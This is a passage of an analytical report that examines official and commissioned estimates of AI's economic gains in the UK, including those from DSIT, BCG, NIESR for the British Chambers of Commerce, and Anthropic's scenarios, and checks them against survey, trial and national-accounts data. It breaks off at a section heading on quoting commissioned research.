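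Official estimates of past productivity also changed in September 2026, when the Office for National Statistics published a new way of measuring hours worked that makes fuller allowance for annual leave. Output per hour grew by 0.4% a year between 2010 and 2024 on the old method and by 1.0% on the new one. Total output is almost the same on both, so DSIT's baseline barely changes. But the OECD's medium scenario now looks less ambitious. An extra 0.97 percentage points a year would have more than tripled the old growth rate, but would only double the new one.

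### If people work fewer hours

DSIT assumed that AI would leave total hours worked unchanged. Each 1% fall in hours would reduce GVA in 2030 by about £30 billion, so a 4% fall would cancel the medium gain. With about 35 million people in work, a 4% fall is equivalent to losing 1.4 million jobs.

A fall that large is not the most likely outcome, because people who lose one job often find another, and firms that become more productive may expand. The UK government found the evidence on jobs unsettled. Vacancies had fallen faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but the studies could not establish that AI was the cause, and detailed Danish data showed no measurable effect on workers' hours or earnings. Those studies cover at most the first few years of adoption, so they provide little evidence about 2030.

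Hours could also fall because workers tend to take some of their gains as free time when they get richer. In its October 2026 forecast, the OBR assumed that average hours would fall more slowly than before the financial crisis, because weak productivity growth limits how much extra leisure workers can afford. By the same reasoning, a strong boost to productivity from AI should make hours fall faster. People would be better off, but GVA would not count the part of the benefit they took as free time.

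DSIT's assumption is therefore a little generous even if AI causes no unemployment. If people used a tenth of a 4.1% productivity gain to work shorter hours, the central estimate would drop by about £12 billion.

### How the government announced the figure

The earliest official use of the range appears to be in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that opened on 21 October 2025. DSIT wrote that the OECD's rates, "if fully realised", could be worth "up to £55 billion to £140 billion" a year in extra output by 2030. DSIT revised the page on 29 October and again in December, so it may have added the range after the launch, but Lloyd had quoted it in the Lords by 17 November. If the range was there from the start, DSIT published it eight days before Skills England's press release about a "£400bn AI skills gap".

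DSIT used the old baseline because it calculated its range before the OBR published its November forecast, and it did not rerun the calculation before publishing the method in January.

The footnote in the call for evidence cites only the OECD study, although DSIT converted the rates into pounds itself. The explainer that readers needed to check the conversion came out three months later. The call for evidence also said that 21% of UK businesses use AI, but didn't mention that the calculation starts from 5%. Both figures can be right, because the 21% includes occasional use.

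The government's press release on 28 January 2026, the day the method came out, gave only the top of the range. *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* describes wider adoption of AI as "potentially unlocking up to £140 billion in annual economic output". It omits the lower end, the medium case and the year 2030. "Up to" accurately describes DSIT's rapid case, but a reader could not tell from the release that the slow case was well under half as much.

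The release was about training, for which DSIT had a separate estimate. In the explainer, DSIT assumed that training would raise each worker's output by 1%. With 10 million workers producing an average of £77,000 each, the gain is over £7.5 billion a year. DSIT called the assumption cautious and the result highly uncertain. It is still the relevant figure for the training programme, and it is about a twentieth of the £140 billion that the government used to promote the programme.

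The same press release also quoted supporters of the programme who used the larger estimate. Maureen Costello of Google Cloud said that AI training was key to a productivity boost "worth over £400 billion in growth by 2030". Sue Duke of LinkedIn put AI's potential at more than £400 billion but gave no date. The government published both quotations below its own figure of £140 billion and did not comment on the difference.

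Government documents published that day gave different figures for the OECD's top rate. The labour market assessment put it at 1.2 percentage points a year, while DSIT used 1.27 and rounded it to 1.3. Using 1.2 would reduce the top of DSIT's range in pounds to about £133 billion.

Later statements returned to the full range. Lloyd repeated it to the Lords on 28 April 2026, according to UK Parliament, and credited the OECD. In June, DSIT included a footnote in the *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI adoption plans* that directed readers to the explainer for the method. DSIT had promised to update the analysis as new evidence emerged, but the figures in Narayan's October 2026 answer were the same as a year earlier.

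Narayan added the emphasis on £120 billion. In the explainer, £117 billion is only a worked example of the medium scenario, and DSIT did not call it a central estimate. Narayan's answer seems to have been the first official statement to treat it as one.

He also credited part of the gain to investment in data, but the source of that claim is unclear. The call for evidence, the explainer, the interim response and Lloyd's two answers all attribute the range to AI alone. The phrase may come from the UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026), which values such investment at £287–303 billion, or 11–12% of GVA. But that is an estimate of investment in a past year, and DSIT's five equations contain no term for data. If officials had added the effect of data investment to that of AI, the range should have risen, but it was still £55–140 billion.

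## Estimates published in 2026 by BCG and the British Chambers of Commerce

Two more estimates for the UK came out after DSIT published its method in January 2026. One is also £400 billion, but it measures something different. In June, Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right* that ready-made AI tools such as chatbots could add about £400 billion to UK GDP over a decade if firms used them widely. Specialised tools, with work reorganised around them, could bring the gain to about £1 trillion. All five authors work for the consultancy BCG, where Raoul Ruparel is UK chief economist.

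The other estimate is a gain of more than 10% of GDP by the end of 2031. It comes from modelling that the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) did for the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC), a business group.

### How BCG's formula works

BCG used the same kind of task-based formula as the OECD economists and applied it to 19 sectors:

Gain in total factor productivity = gain per worker × task exposure × change in adoption

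In a hypothetical sector with 1,000 workers, 300 have jobs where AI can help with much of the work. If those jobs have an average exposure score of 0.6 out of 1, the sector's score is 30% × 0.6, or 18%. If workers who use AI become 15% more productive and the share of firms using it rises by 68 percentage points, total factor productivity rises by 15% × 18% × 68%, or 1.8%. BCG multiplied this kind of result by 1.75 to allow for investment, which here gives a 3.2% rise in output per worker.

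The exposure scores come from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, which scores whole occupations and sorts them into four tiers. The OECD economists had instead used yes-or-no ratings of individual tasks. BCG counted only the two most exposed tiers for ready-made tools and added the third for specialised ones. (Ruparel and colleagues describe the ready-made case as covering all three, which contradicts BCG's method note.)

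BCG departed further from the OECD on the gain per worker. The OECD economists assumed 30% in every sector, whereas BCG reviewed over 175 sources, kept 90 results and set a separate gain for each sector. For sectors without strong evidence of their own, BCG used 15%, the average of 15 results on common tasks such as scheduling and email. Those results ranged from 2.5% to 45.9%.

BCG modelled AI adoption with an S-curve based on how the internet spread in the UK. The share of firms using AI rises from 8% in 2026 to about 76% in 2036, compared with 47% by 2034 in the OECD's medium scenario.

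| | BCG, ready-made tools | BCG, specialised tools in 12 sectors | OECD, medium scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per worker × exposure (implied) | about 2.5% | about 6.7% | about 14% |
| Adoption counted | 68 points | 68 points | 47 points |
| Multiplier for investment | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Gain in labour productivity after ten years | about 3% | about 8% | 10.1% |

The first row is each result divided by the two numbers below it. It shows why BCG's gains are smaller even though BCG expects far more firms to adopt AI. BCG uses lower gains per worker and a narrower measure of exposure. These differences explain more of the gap than the one BCG cites, which is that the OECD economists assumed "expanded future AI capabilities" while BCG used only current ones. Those expanded capabilities were the language models of 2023 with extra software, which firms can now buy.

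### A ten-year total

BCG's £400 billion must be a cumulative ten-year total, because the gain in 2036 alone would be much smaller. Ruparel and colleagues gave the figure alongside an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, which would make the economy about 3% larger after ten years. If DSIT's baseline keeps growing at 1.5% a year after 2030, UK GVA will be about £3.1 trillion in 2036, and 3% of that is roughly £90 billion.

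BCG's method note defines cumulative GDP as the sum of each year's gain from 2027 to 2036. It also gives the formula for BCG's adoption curve, so readers can recalculate the total. The table shows this calculation using the 2024 GVA of £2,568 billion.

| Year | Firms using AI | Share of full gain | Extra output, ready-made tools | Extra output, specialised tools in 12 sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
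| 2027 | 11% | 5% | £4bn | £10bn |
| 2030 | 29% | 31% | £24bn | £64bn |
| 2032 | 47% | 57% | £44bn | £117bn |
| 2034 | 64% | 82% | £63bn | £168bn |
| 2036 | 76% | 100% | £77bn | £205bn |
| All ten years | | | £395bn | £1,052bn |

The totals are very close to the published £400 billion and £1 trillion. This suggests that BCG measured the gain against the economy's present size, which would explain why the gain in the final year is £77 billion rather than £90 billion.

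Ready-made tools add £24 billion in 2030, less than half of DSIT's slow case and about 6% of Public First's estimate for that year. Even the £1 trillion scenario adds only £64 billion in 2030, near the bottom of DSIT's range. DSIT's medium case, added up on the same basis over its own ten years, comes to about £1.2 trillion. DSIT's estimate is therefore the more optimistic, although £120 billion sounds far smaller than the ten-year total of £1 trillion.

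Readers could easily misunderstand the claim that AI might "add around £400 billion to GDP", because GDP is normally an annual figure. A gain of £1 trillion in a single year would be almost a third of the economy expected in 2036.

### What BCG assumed, and what it sells

The multiplier of 1.75 is one divided by 0.57, the labour share that Acemoglu used for work exposed to AI. Dividing by this share raised BCG's estimate. Acemoglu had multiplied by it, which lowered his estimate, because he assumed that AI saves labour but not equipment. If AI saves only labour, multiplying by the share cancels out BCG's division, and the gain from ready-made tools is 1.7% instead of 3%.

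BCG's starting point for adoption, 8%, is also debatable. It is the share of UK firms that process data using machine learning, according to an official survey from March 2026. In the same survey, about 35% used AI of any kind. BCG argued that the narrower measure better reflects the use that raises productivity. That makes sense for specialised tools, but a firm whose staff use a chatbot has already adopted a ready-made tool. Starting the same curve at 35% makes the gain in 2036 about a fifth smaller, but slightly raises the ten-year total because more of the gain arrives early.

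Some of the evidence may be too favourable. Where a single source gave a range of gains, BCG used the top of it, so a study that found 10% to 30% counted as 30%. It also treated every hour saved as an hour of extra output. But it assumed that AI would not improve over ten years. Ruparel and colleagues noted that their software figures might already look modest, because firms had not yet realised the gains from the rapid advances since the start of 2026. BCG calls its model an estimate of potential and "not a GDP forecast".

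BCG has an interest in the result because it advises companies on reorganising their work around AI, and in the model that kind of change adds £500–600 billion. Some of the evidence comes from BCG's own client projects. Ruparel and colleagues cite, for example, the consumer goods company Reckitt, whose marketing staff cut the time they spent on routine tasks by up to 90%. Outsiders cannot easily check such cases, and consultancies are more likely to write up projects that went well.

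The distinction may still be right. Research on earlier technologies also found that firms gained most after they reorganised, and BCG's estimate for ready-made tools, where it has less to sell, is modest. The extra £500–600 billion most needs independent evidence. Nearly all of it comes from six sectors, including finance, IT and professional services. Extending specialised tools to six more, including manufacturing and retail, raises the total only from £900 billion to £1 trillion.

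### The 10% estimate for the British Chambers of Commerce

The BCC's director general, Shevaun Haviland, drew on the NIESR modelling in a speech for the group's AI Adoption Summit on 8 December 2026. Hughes (2026) reported in *UK must not let other countries pull ahead in use of AI* that NIESR used two scenarios already published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By 2030, AI makes 4% of tasks 35% more productive in the moderate scenario and 12% of tasks 57% more productive in the substantial one. The gains start in 2027, and GDP could be more than 10% higher by the end of 2031.

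A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. Multiplying 12% by 57% gives a direct gain of 6.8%, and the OECD's multiplier of 1.5 for investment raises it to 10.3%. The same steps give about 2% for the moderate scenario. NIESR may well have used a more elaborate method. The BCC's regular forecasts use NIESR's model of the world economy, according to the British Chambers of Commerce's *Quarterly Economic Forecast Q2 2026* (2026), but Hughes did not report whether the AI modelling also used it.

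The BCC's upper figure, a 10% gain, would be worth about £290 billion in 2031. Reaching it in five years would require AI to add about 1.9 percentage points a year to growth, more than the 1.5 points in the IMF's most optimistic scenario. Extending DSIT's equations by a year gives gains of 2.3% in the slow case, 5.2% in the medium case and 6.4% in the rapid case. The BCC's upper figure is well above this range, while the moderate scenario is slightly below it.

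If the simple calculation is roughly right, about a third of the 10% depends on firms investing more. In June the British Chambers of Commerce forecast that business investment would fall by 2.2% in 2026. Investment could recover once firms start to see returns from AI, but it would have to recover quickly to have much effect by 2031.

### What Anthropic's scenarios assume

The scenarios come from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They modelled the US economy up to 2030 and compared it with an economy without AI.

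| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Hughes reported the numbers in the third and fourth rows, so the BCC's "moderate" scenario is Anthropic's "modest" one. Hughes did not describe the extreme scenario, in which unemployment among office and professional workers reaches almost one in five.

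Korinek and colleagues described the scenarios as "not predictions" and gave them no probabilities. The scenarios start from measurements, but their 2030 values are assumptions. They estimated that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The substantial scenario requires this share to grow almost ninefold in three and a half years. The gain per task is easier to believe, because trials and results from leading firms support gains of roughly 35% to 57%, and an estimate based on conversations with Claude was several times higher.

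They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario. The survey is evidence of what people expect, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how fast firms will change.

The BCC presents the 10% as what the UK could gain from adopting AI more widely, but the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI is. If firms used AI as widely as in the substantial scenario but AI were no better than in the modest one, it would make 8% of tasks 35% more productive, and the simple calculation would give a gain of about 4%. The rest of the 10% depends on AI becoming useful for more tasks and better at each of them, which British firms and ministers have little control over.

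Haviland also said that wider adoption could bring "better jobs and rising prosperity across the country". In Anthropic's substantial scenario, however, about nine-tenths of the extra US output goes to the owners of capital. GDP rises by 8.3% while labour's share falls from 60% to 56.1%, so workers' total income is only about 1% higher than it would be without AI. Office and professional jobs fall by 4%. A UK model could give a different split, but pay does not necessarily rise much when GDP does.

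Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data, while others regarded the extreme one as a thought experiment. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out robots that could do physical work, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stopped at 2030. NIESR's results run almost two years past 2030.

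Anthropic sells AI and benefits if businesses expect large returns from it, but its scenarios also include job losses and a falling share of income for workers, which do not obviously help it sell AI. Anyone can use the scenarios, so NIESR's use of them does not show that Anthropic paid for or influenced its work. The BCC, which commissioned the modelling, wants the government to make AI adoption a national priority, give firms incentives to invest in technology and provide clearer regulation, according to Hughes. Haviland planned to ask the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to put AI adoption at the centre of a ten-year plan due later that month.

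Several of the organisations behind the UK estimates are also represented in the British Chambers of Commerce's *BCC AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), an essay collection published in November. Narayan wrote a foreword, and the head of Google UK, a director at Microsoft UK and Ruparel wrote chapters. The BCC states that the contributors wrote independently and that it does not necessarily share their views. But when several of them repeat an estimate, the repetition adds no evidence for it.

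### Coyle's objection

The economist Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, made a different kind of criticism on 3 December 2026 in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*. She discussed Anthropic's scenarios and argued that almost all economic studies of AI focus on supply. They estimate how much more people could produce, but few address what the extra output would be for. She argued that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, so growth depends on finding new problems that people care about solving.

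She supports this with the history of printing and electricity. A fifteenth-century scribe took about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing now makes up 0.5% of UK GDP, though a scribe might have predicted that it would become the main source of economic growth. Electricity generation makes up about 2%. Both are essential, but they became so cheap that growth moved elsewhere. Coyle expects the same of AI and predicts that value will shift towards human relationships and trust.

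A modeller could reply that this shrinkage is Baumol's disease, which some of the calculations already allow for. In Korinek and colleagues' model, if a kind of work that takes up 10% of spending becomes 57% more productive, its share falls to about 8%. GDP still rises, because some of the people who did that work can produce something else. Electricity's 2% share is likewise small because its price is low, and the economy would lose far more than 2% of its output without it.

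The reply is weaker for BCG, which kept every sector's share of the economy fixed. If AI halves the time an audit takes, an audit firm cannot sell twice as many audits, because the number of companies that need one has not changed. The saved time adds to output only if the auditors do other work, at the firm or elsewhere. Ruparel and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out new demand and movement between sectors, and thought this probably made their estimates conservative. That may be true for new products, but keeping shares fixed makes the estimate too high for the audit firm.

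The modeller's assumption that displaced workers find other work has held over several decades, as Coyle's own examples of candle makers and lamplighters show. The estimates for 2030 and 2031 allow much less time for that. Korinek and colleagues also left out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, which would leave other firms with fewer customers. A central bank could respond by cutting interest rates, but the audit firm would still have to find out what else its clients want to buy.

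## What has been measured of AI's effect in the UK

The forecasts for 2030 multiply together how many firms use AI, how much of their work it can speed up, and by how much. By late 2026, researchers had collected British data on each of these inputs, and official statistics on growth and investment ran to September. The data on the inputs are more useful so far, because even if DSIT's central estimate is right, AI's effect on the economy in 2026 should be too small to pick out in the national figures.

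### How many firms use AI

DSIT's estimate depends on the share of firms that use AI in their core business. The formula in *AI Skills Boost* gives a share for 2026 of 7.2% in the slow case, 7.8% in the medium case and 8.2% in the rapid case. The three cases are only a percentage point apart at this stage, so a survey could show whether all three are too high or too low, but could hardly show which one the UK is following.

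The largest source is a fortnightly survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). In June 2026, 38,637 firms took part, about 27% of those asked. About 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 12% in September 2023. The share is lower when the smallest firms are included. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports 25% for all firms in late December 2025, up 15 percentage points since September 2023. The survey excludes finance and insurance, one of the sectors where AI could speed up the most work.

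The 35% figure is more than four times DSIT's path, but it comes from a very broad question. The ONS gives firms a list of technologies, including text generation, visual content creation and robotics, and asks which they currently use, so a café that made its menu with an image generator counts as much as a law firm that drafts every contract with AI.

In June the ONS also began asking how much firms use AI. Only 10% of firms with ten or more employees that use AI answered "extensively". That is 3.5% of all firms that size, less than half the share on DSIT's path. This measure is probably too strict, because the questionnaire doesn't define "extensively". An architect's practice that uses AI on every set of drawings but for nothing else might well answer "on a limited basis".

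There are three other rough ways to estimate core use:

- In 2024, about a fifth of the European firms that used AI used it in their core business. A fifth of 35% is 7%.
- The share of all UK firms using AI doubled between September 2024 and September 2026. If core use also doubled from the OECD's 5%, it is now 10%.
- Around 31% of the smallest AI users employ it to provide or personalise what they sell, and the share is lower among larger firms. That makes 11% a ceiling for firms with ten or more staff, if this is what core use means.

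Adoption as DSIT defines it therefore seems close to the assumed 8%, and possibly a little above it. The comparison can't be exact because the 5% starting point was an estimate.

The ONS calls adoption "relatively shallow", partly because the average AI-using firm uses only 1.6 AI technologies, up from 1.4 in 2023. That count is a poor guide to depth, because a software company that used a chatbot for emails in 2023 and has AI agents writing most of its code in 2026 would report the same single technology in both years. The ONS accepts that the measure is imperfect and is considering new questions about agents.

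The government's own surveys show faster growth. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 firms with at least five employees, conducted between February and May 2025, found that 16% used AI. A year later, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) repeated the survey with 3,503 interviews. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share had doubled to 32%. The department released these results on 29 October, three days after Narayan's answer to Spencer.

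### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give much higher rates. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found that 41% of firms that handle digital data used AI for at least one purpose between October 2025 and January 2026. Since 86% of firms handle such data, that is about 35% of all firms, ten points above the ONS figure for the same winter. Differences in question wording may explain some of the gap. A plumber who writes quotes with ChatGPT would probably say yes if asked about using AI, but might not recognise this as "text generation using Large Language Models".

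Survey estimates of AI adoption also depend on who answers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the US, Germany and Australia. According to the ONS, 71% of the British firms they surveyed used AI. An executive may count any use in the company, however small. Across the four countries, executives who used AI themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, used a British Chambers of Commerce survey from early 2026, in which over half of responding firms had adopted AI. Most of those adopters relied on general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

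Surveys of workers count people who use AI without their employer's involvement. DSIT's interviewers asked to speak to the person in charge of technology, who may not know about such use.

| Source | Period | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | June 2026 | Firms with 10+ staff using AI "extensively" | 3.5% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Firms with 10+ staff processing data with machine learning | 12% |
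| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | January–April 2026 | Firms using at least one AI technology | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | Firms with 10+ staff using any listed AI technology | 35% |
| UK government | October 2025–January 2026 | Firms with digital data using AI for any purpose | 41% |
| Bharier and colleagues | Early 2026 | Responding small and medium firms using AI | Over 50% |
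| ONS | May–June 2026 | Workers using AI for work or education | 55% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published 2026 | UK firms whose executives report any use | 71% |

Putting one of the higher rates into the OECD formula would greatly inflate the result, because most of the firms counted in the lower half of the table do not use AI for every task it suits. In DSIT's 2025 survey, only 30% of staff at the average AI-using firm used AI.

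### How much of the work AI can speed up

Researchers rate task exposure because they cannot observe it directly. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) used what British workers said about their own jobs in 2023 and 2024 instead of the usual American list of tasks. For each of 44 activities in each of 25 occupational groups, they had language models rate how likely AI was to cut the time needed by at least a quarter. They then weighted the ratings by how important each worker said the activity was.

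In the British study, 94% of jobs had some exposure to AI, but only 13% had more than half of their work exposed. The OECD's medium scenario implies that AI could speed up about 48% of tasks across the British economy. For the average job in the British study to reach that level, most of the other 87% would need to have just under half of their work exposed. The OECD's figure therefore looks high for the AI of that period, though not necessarily for the systems that firms could buy by late 2026.

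### Trials of AI at work

The gain per task is easier to test, because researchers can give AI to some people and not to others. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes its own trial of this kind in *AI and the future of work*. It recruited 500 people online, set them tasks based on four activities common to many jobs, and randomly chose who could use a leading language model from early 2025. An AI system graded the answers, and people checked a sample of the grades.

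| Task | Change in quality | Change in time | Change in points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a process | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organising and planning work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |
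| All four | +25% | No clear change | +61% |

AI may have saved time despite the finding of "no clear change". Points per minute are quality divided by time, so a 61% rise in points per minute with a 25% rise in quality implies that people took about 22% less time. With 500 participants, the institute couldn't rule out that this saving was due to chance.

These results are broadly consistent with the 30% gain that the OECD economists assumed. They support Public First's £400 billion estimate less well, because it is based on tasks where AI could at least halve the time taken. The largest saving in the trial was 42%, and there was no clear saving on the other three tasks.

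The quality gain is harder to value. A report that scores 25% higher does not sell for 25% more, and a rushed answer that earns 10 points in five minutes gets the same points-per-minute score as a careful one that earns 20 in ten. The tasks also required no specialist knowledge, and AI may help people less in their own jobs, where they know things a chatbot doesn't. But models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and the institute plans to test agents that do the tasks with little human input.

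In late 2024 the Government Digital Service also ran a trial that gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Over 220 working days that comes to about 95 hours a year, close to the 100 hours that Public First had modelled.

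The 26-minute saving is users' own estimate rather than a timed measurement. In a smaller pilot with 1,000 licences, staff at the Department for Business and Trade also reported savings. But when evaluators watched small groups do set tasks, Copilot users made slides faster than non-users, but the slides were worse, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the reported savings had made the department more productive, although they had not designed the pilot to measure that.

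Even at face value, the 26 minutes saved is only about 6% of a working day. The OECD's medium scenario assumes that AI makes 48% of an adopting firm's tasks 30% more productive, which implies a gain of about 14% for the firm. A better assistant than the one from 2024 might well close that gap. So far, though, the trials support the OECD's 30% gain on a single suitable task much better than its 14% gain across a whole organisation.

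### From faster work to more output

Programmers are a good test of whether faster work leads to more output, because they adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

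That is a large gain with no obvious loss of quality. But developers told to double their number of pull requests can also do so by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and a pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

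A 180% increase in coding speed can lead to only 30% more releases because coding is only part of the work. For example, a team might spend 36% of its time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release that used to take 100 days takes 77, so the team can release 30% more. Even if the coding took no time at all, the team could release only 56% more. To go beyond that, it has to use AI for the other 64% of its work as well. Doing so became much more practical during 2026 as agents improved.

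If developers release 30% more apps and people spend no more time or money on apps, the average app earns less. This is close to Coyle's objection that studies of AI neglect what the extra output is for. Part of the gain can still add to GVA if firms produce the same software with fewer people and those people find other work.

Firms using AI report productivity gains more often than revenue gains. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 75% of AI users picked improved workforce productivity from a list of effects. When asked directly, 56% said employees' overall productivity had risen. Only 12% reported higher revenue, and 77% reported no change.

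Senior executives were far less positive, with nine in ten telling Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity at their firm over the past three years. Some of those firms don't use AI, but even if every firm that reported an effect does, only about one in seven AI-using firms had noticed one. The person in charge of technology, who answered DSIT's questions, may be more inclined to think that it works. An executive may also miss a saving of a few minutes a day that doesn't show up in the accounts.

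The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, close to the increase of about 1.6% between 2026 and 2029 in DSIT's medium case. But they expected output to rise by only 0.8%, because they also planned to employ 0.7% fewer people. DSIT's method assumes that hours worked do not change. If the executives are right and the people they no longer need do not find work elsewhere, the UK would gain only about half the extra GVA that DSIT's method gives for those years.

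There is little sign of such job losses yet. Among firms that use AI to improve their operations, 6% told the ONS that AI had reduced their headcount, 1% that it had increased it and 63% that it had made no difference. AI may affect hiring sooner than headcount, since a firm can leave posts empty. Henseke and colleagues estimated that by the second quarter of 2025, there were 5.5% fewer job adverts than there would have been if the relationship between AI exposure and hiring had stayed as it was before ChatGPT.

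### Growth and productivity in 2026

UK GDP grew by 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026). Computer programming had its fastest growth in three years, and Grant Fitzner, the ONS's chief economist, said there was continuing evidence that AI-linked businesses had helped. Euronews' *UK economy grows 0.7% in third quarter as AI demand lifts output* (2026) also linked the growth to AI in its headline.

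Fitzner's remark, however, is about the companies that sell AI, whereas DSIT's £120 billion is supposed to come from the organisations that use it producing more. When a software company in Leeds earns more by building AI systems for banks, its GVA rises at once, even if the banks produce no more than before. A boom in AI sales can start years before the buyers become more productive, and it can end without them doing so.

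DSIT's equations imply that AI's effect on users should still be small. In 2026, AI adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in the slow case, 0.3 in the medium case and 0.4 in the rapid case. DSIT's baseline growth without AI is about 1.7% a year. Growth of 1.9% is compatible with any of the three cases, and with AI having no effect.

Estimates of UK productivity growth differ too much to show AI's effect clearly. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* reports that productivity has grown by 1.1% a year since late 2024 on the Resolution Foundation's calculation and by 0.2% on the ONS's. The Resolution Foundation counted workers from payroll records, while the ONS used its labour force survey, which has had well-known problems. The gap of 0.9 percentage points is nearly three times AI's contribution to growth in DSIT's medium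 case.

Economists have reached different conclusions about whether AI is raising UK productivity. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics told clients there was "little evidence" that AI was raising output per hour. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, found "some indication" of an effect in UK industry data, with a pattern like that of earlier key technologies. Both can be right, since a gain in a few industries can be too small to show in the national average.

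Comparisons between industries or firms can overstate AI's effect. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, and the ONS found the same of better-managed firms. Such firms would probably have pulled ahead anyway, so some of the difference in a simple comparison is probably due to good management rather than AI. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but nobody can randomly assign AI to half the country's firms.

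### AI's part in the investment recovery

AI should show up first in investment, because firms have to build data centres and write software before anyone can use them. Business investment grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to mid-2026, compared with 0.5% in the two years before, according to Allas's *AI and growth* (2026). Growth then slowed from 1.8% in the second quarter to 0.4% in the third, although investment was still 3.0% higher than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *UK business investment rises 0.4% in third quarter, slowing from 1.8%* (2026).

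The economist Tera Allas tried to work out how much of the recovery came from AI. Official data do not identify AI investment, so she took annual figures for 10 types of asset in each of 62 industries and sorted the 620 combinations by how closely they were related to AI. She classed software, hardware and research at computing and data companies as "probably" related, software in every other industry as "possibly" related, and vehicles as unlikely to be related.

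| Category | Growth a year, 2022–25 | Share of the increase, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably related to AI | 13.7% | about 13% |
| Possibly related to AI | 6.4% | about two-thirds |
| Unlikely to be related | 0.6% | about a fifth (the remainder) |

The figures leave out housing. On this evidence, AI could account for between about 13% and about 80% of the increase. The share depends on how much of the middle category is AI, and that category includes both a data centre for training models and a supermarket's new payroll system. Even the lower figure isn't a firm minimum, since a computing company's new servers may have nothing to do with AI.

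Allas concluded that it would be premature to call AI a major driver of the recovery. That is a fair reading of the data, which stop at the end of 2025, before some of the investment that companies have announced. The "probably" category grew much faster than the 1.7% a year it averaged between 2019 and 2022, as one would expect if AI spending were rising quickly from a low base, but in 2025 it was still only 2.6% of investment outside housing.

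More AI investment would not necessarily raise GDP much in the short run. When a company fills a British data centre with American servers, the servers count as investment, but statisticians subtract them as imports. The addition to GDP comes mainly from the building work and whatever the data centre earns once it opens.

### The plan for an AI account

The ONS intends to fill part of this gap. Its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, acknowledges that current data are not detailed enough to "fully isolate" AI's impact. The international rules behind the UK's GDP figures date from 2008 and do not mention AI, although they count software and research as investment. New rules agreed in 2025 deal with AI, data and cloud computing more directly.

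A thematic account regroups the national accounts around one subject. An AI account would bring together spending that is now recorded under software, computer services, research and equipment. The ONS has chosen the product categories it considers relevant. It aims to recommend by March 2027 whether a full account is feasible and worth having.

Several measurement problems remain. Many shops, hotels and factories use free AI software, according to the ONS, and free software has no market price to record. When firms build their own AI tools, there is no purchase to record either. Statisticians must also decide which country an AI model belongs to when an American company owns it, runs it in a British data centre and sells it to customers in France.

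If the ONS solves these problems, the account should show how much British firms spend on AI and how much value the AI industry adds. An estimate like DSIT's depends instead on how much less an accountancy firm, for example, would have produced without AI. Firms don't record that figure, so researchers will have to estimate it by comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times. The ONS has begun linking its records of employers and employees, which could make such comparisons possible.

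## The standards for quoting commissioned research

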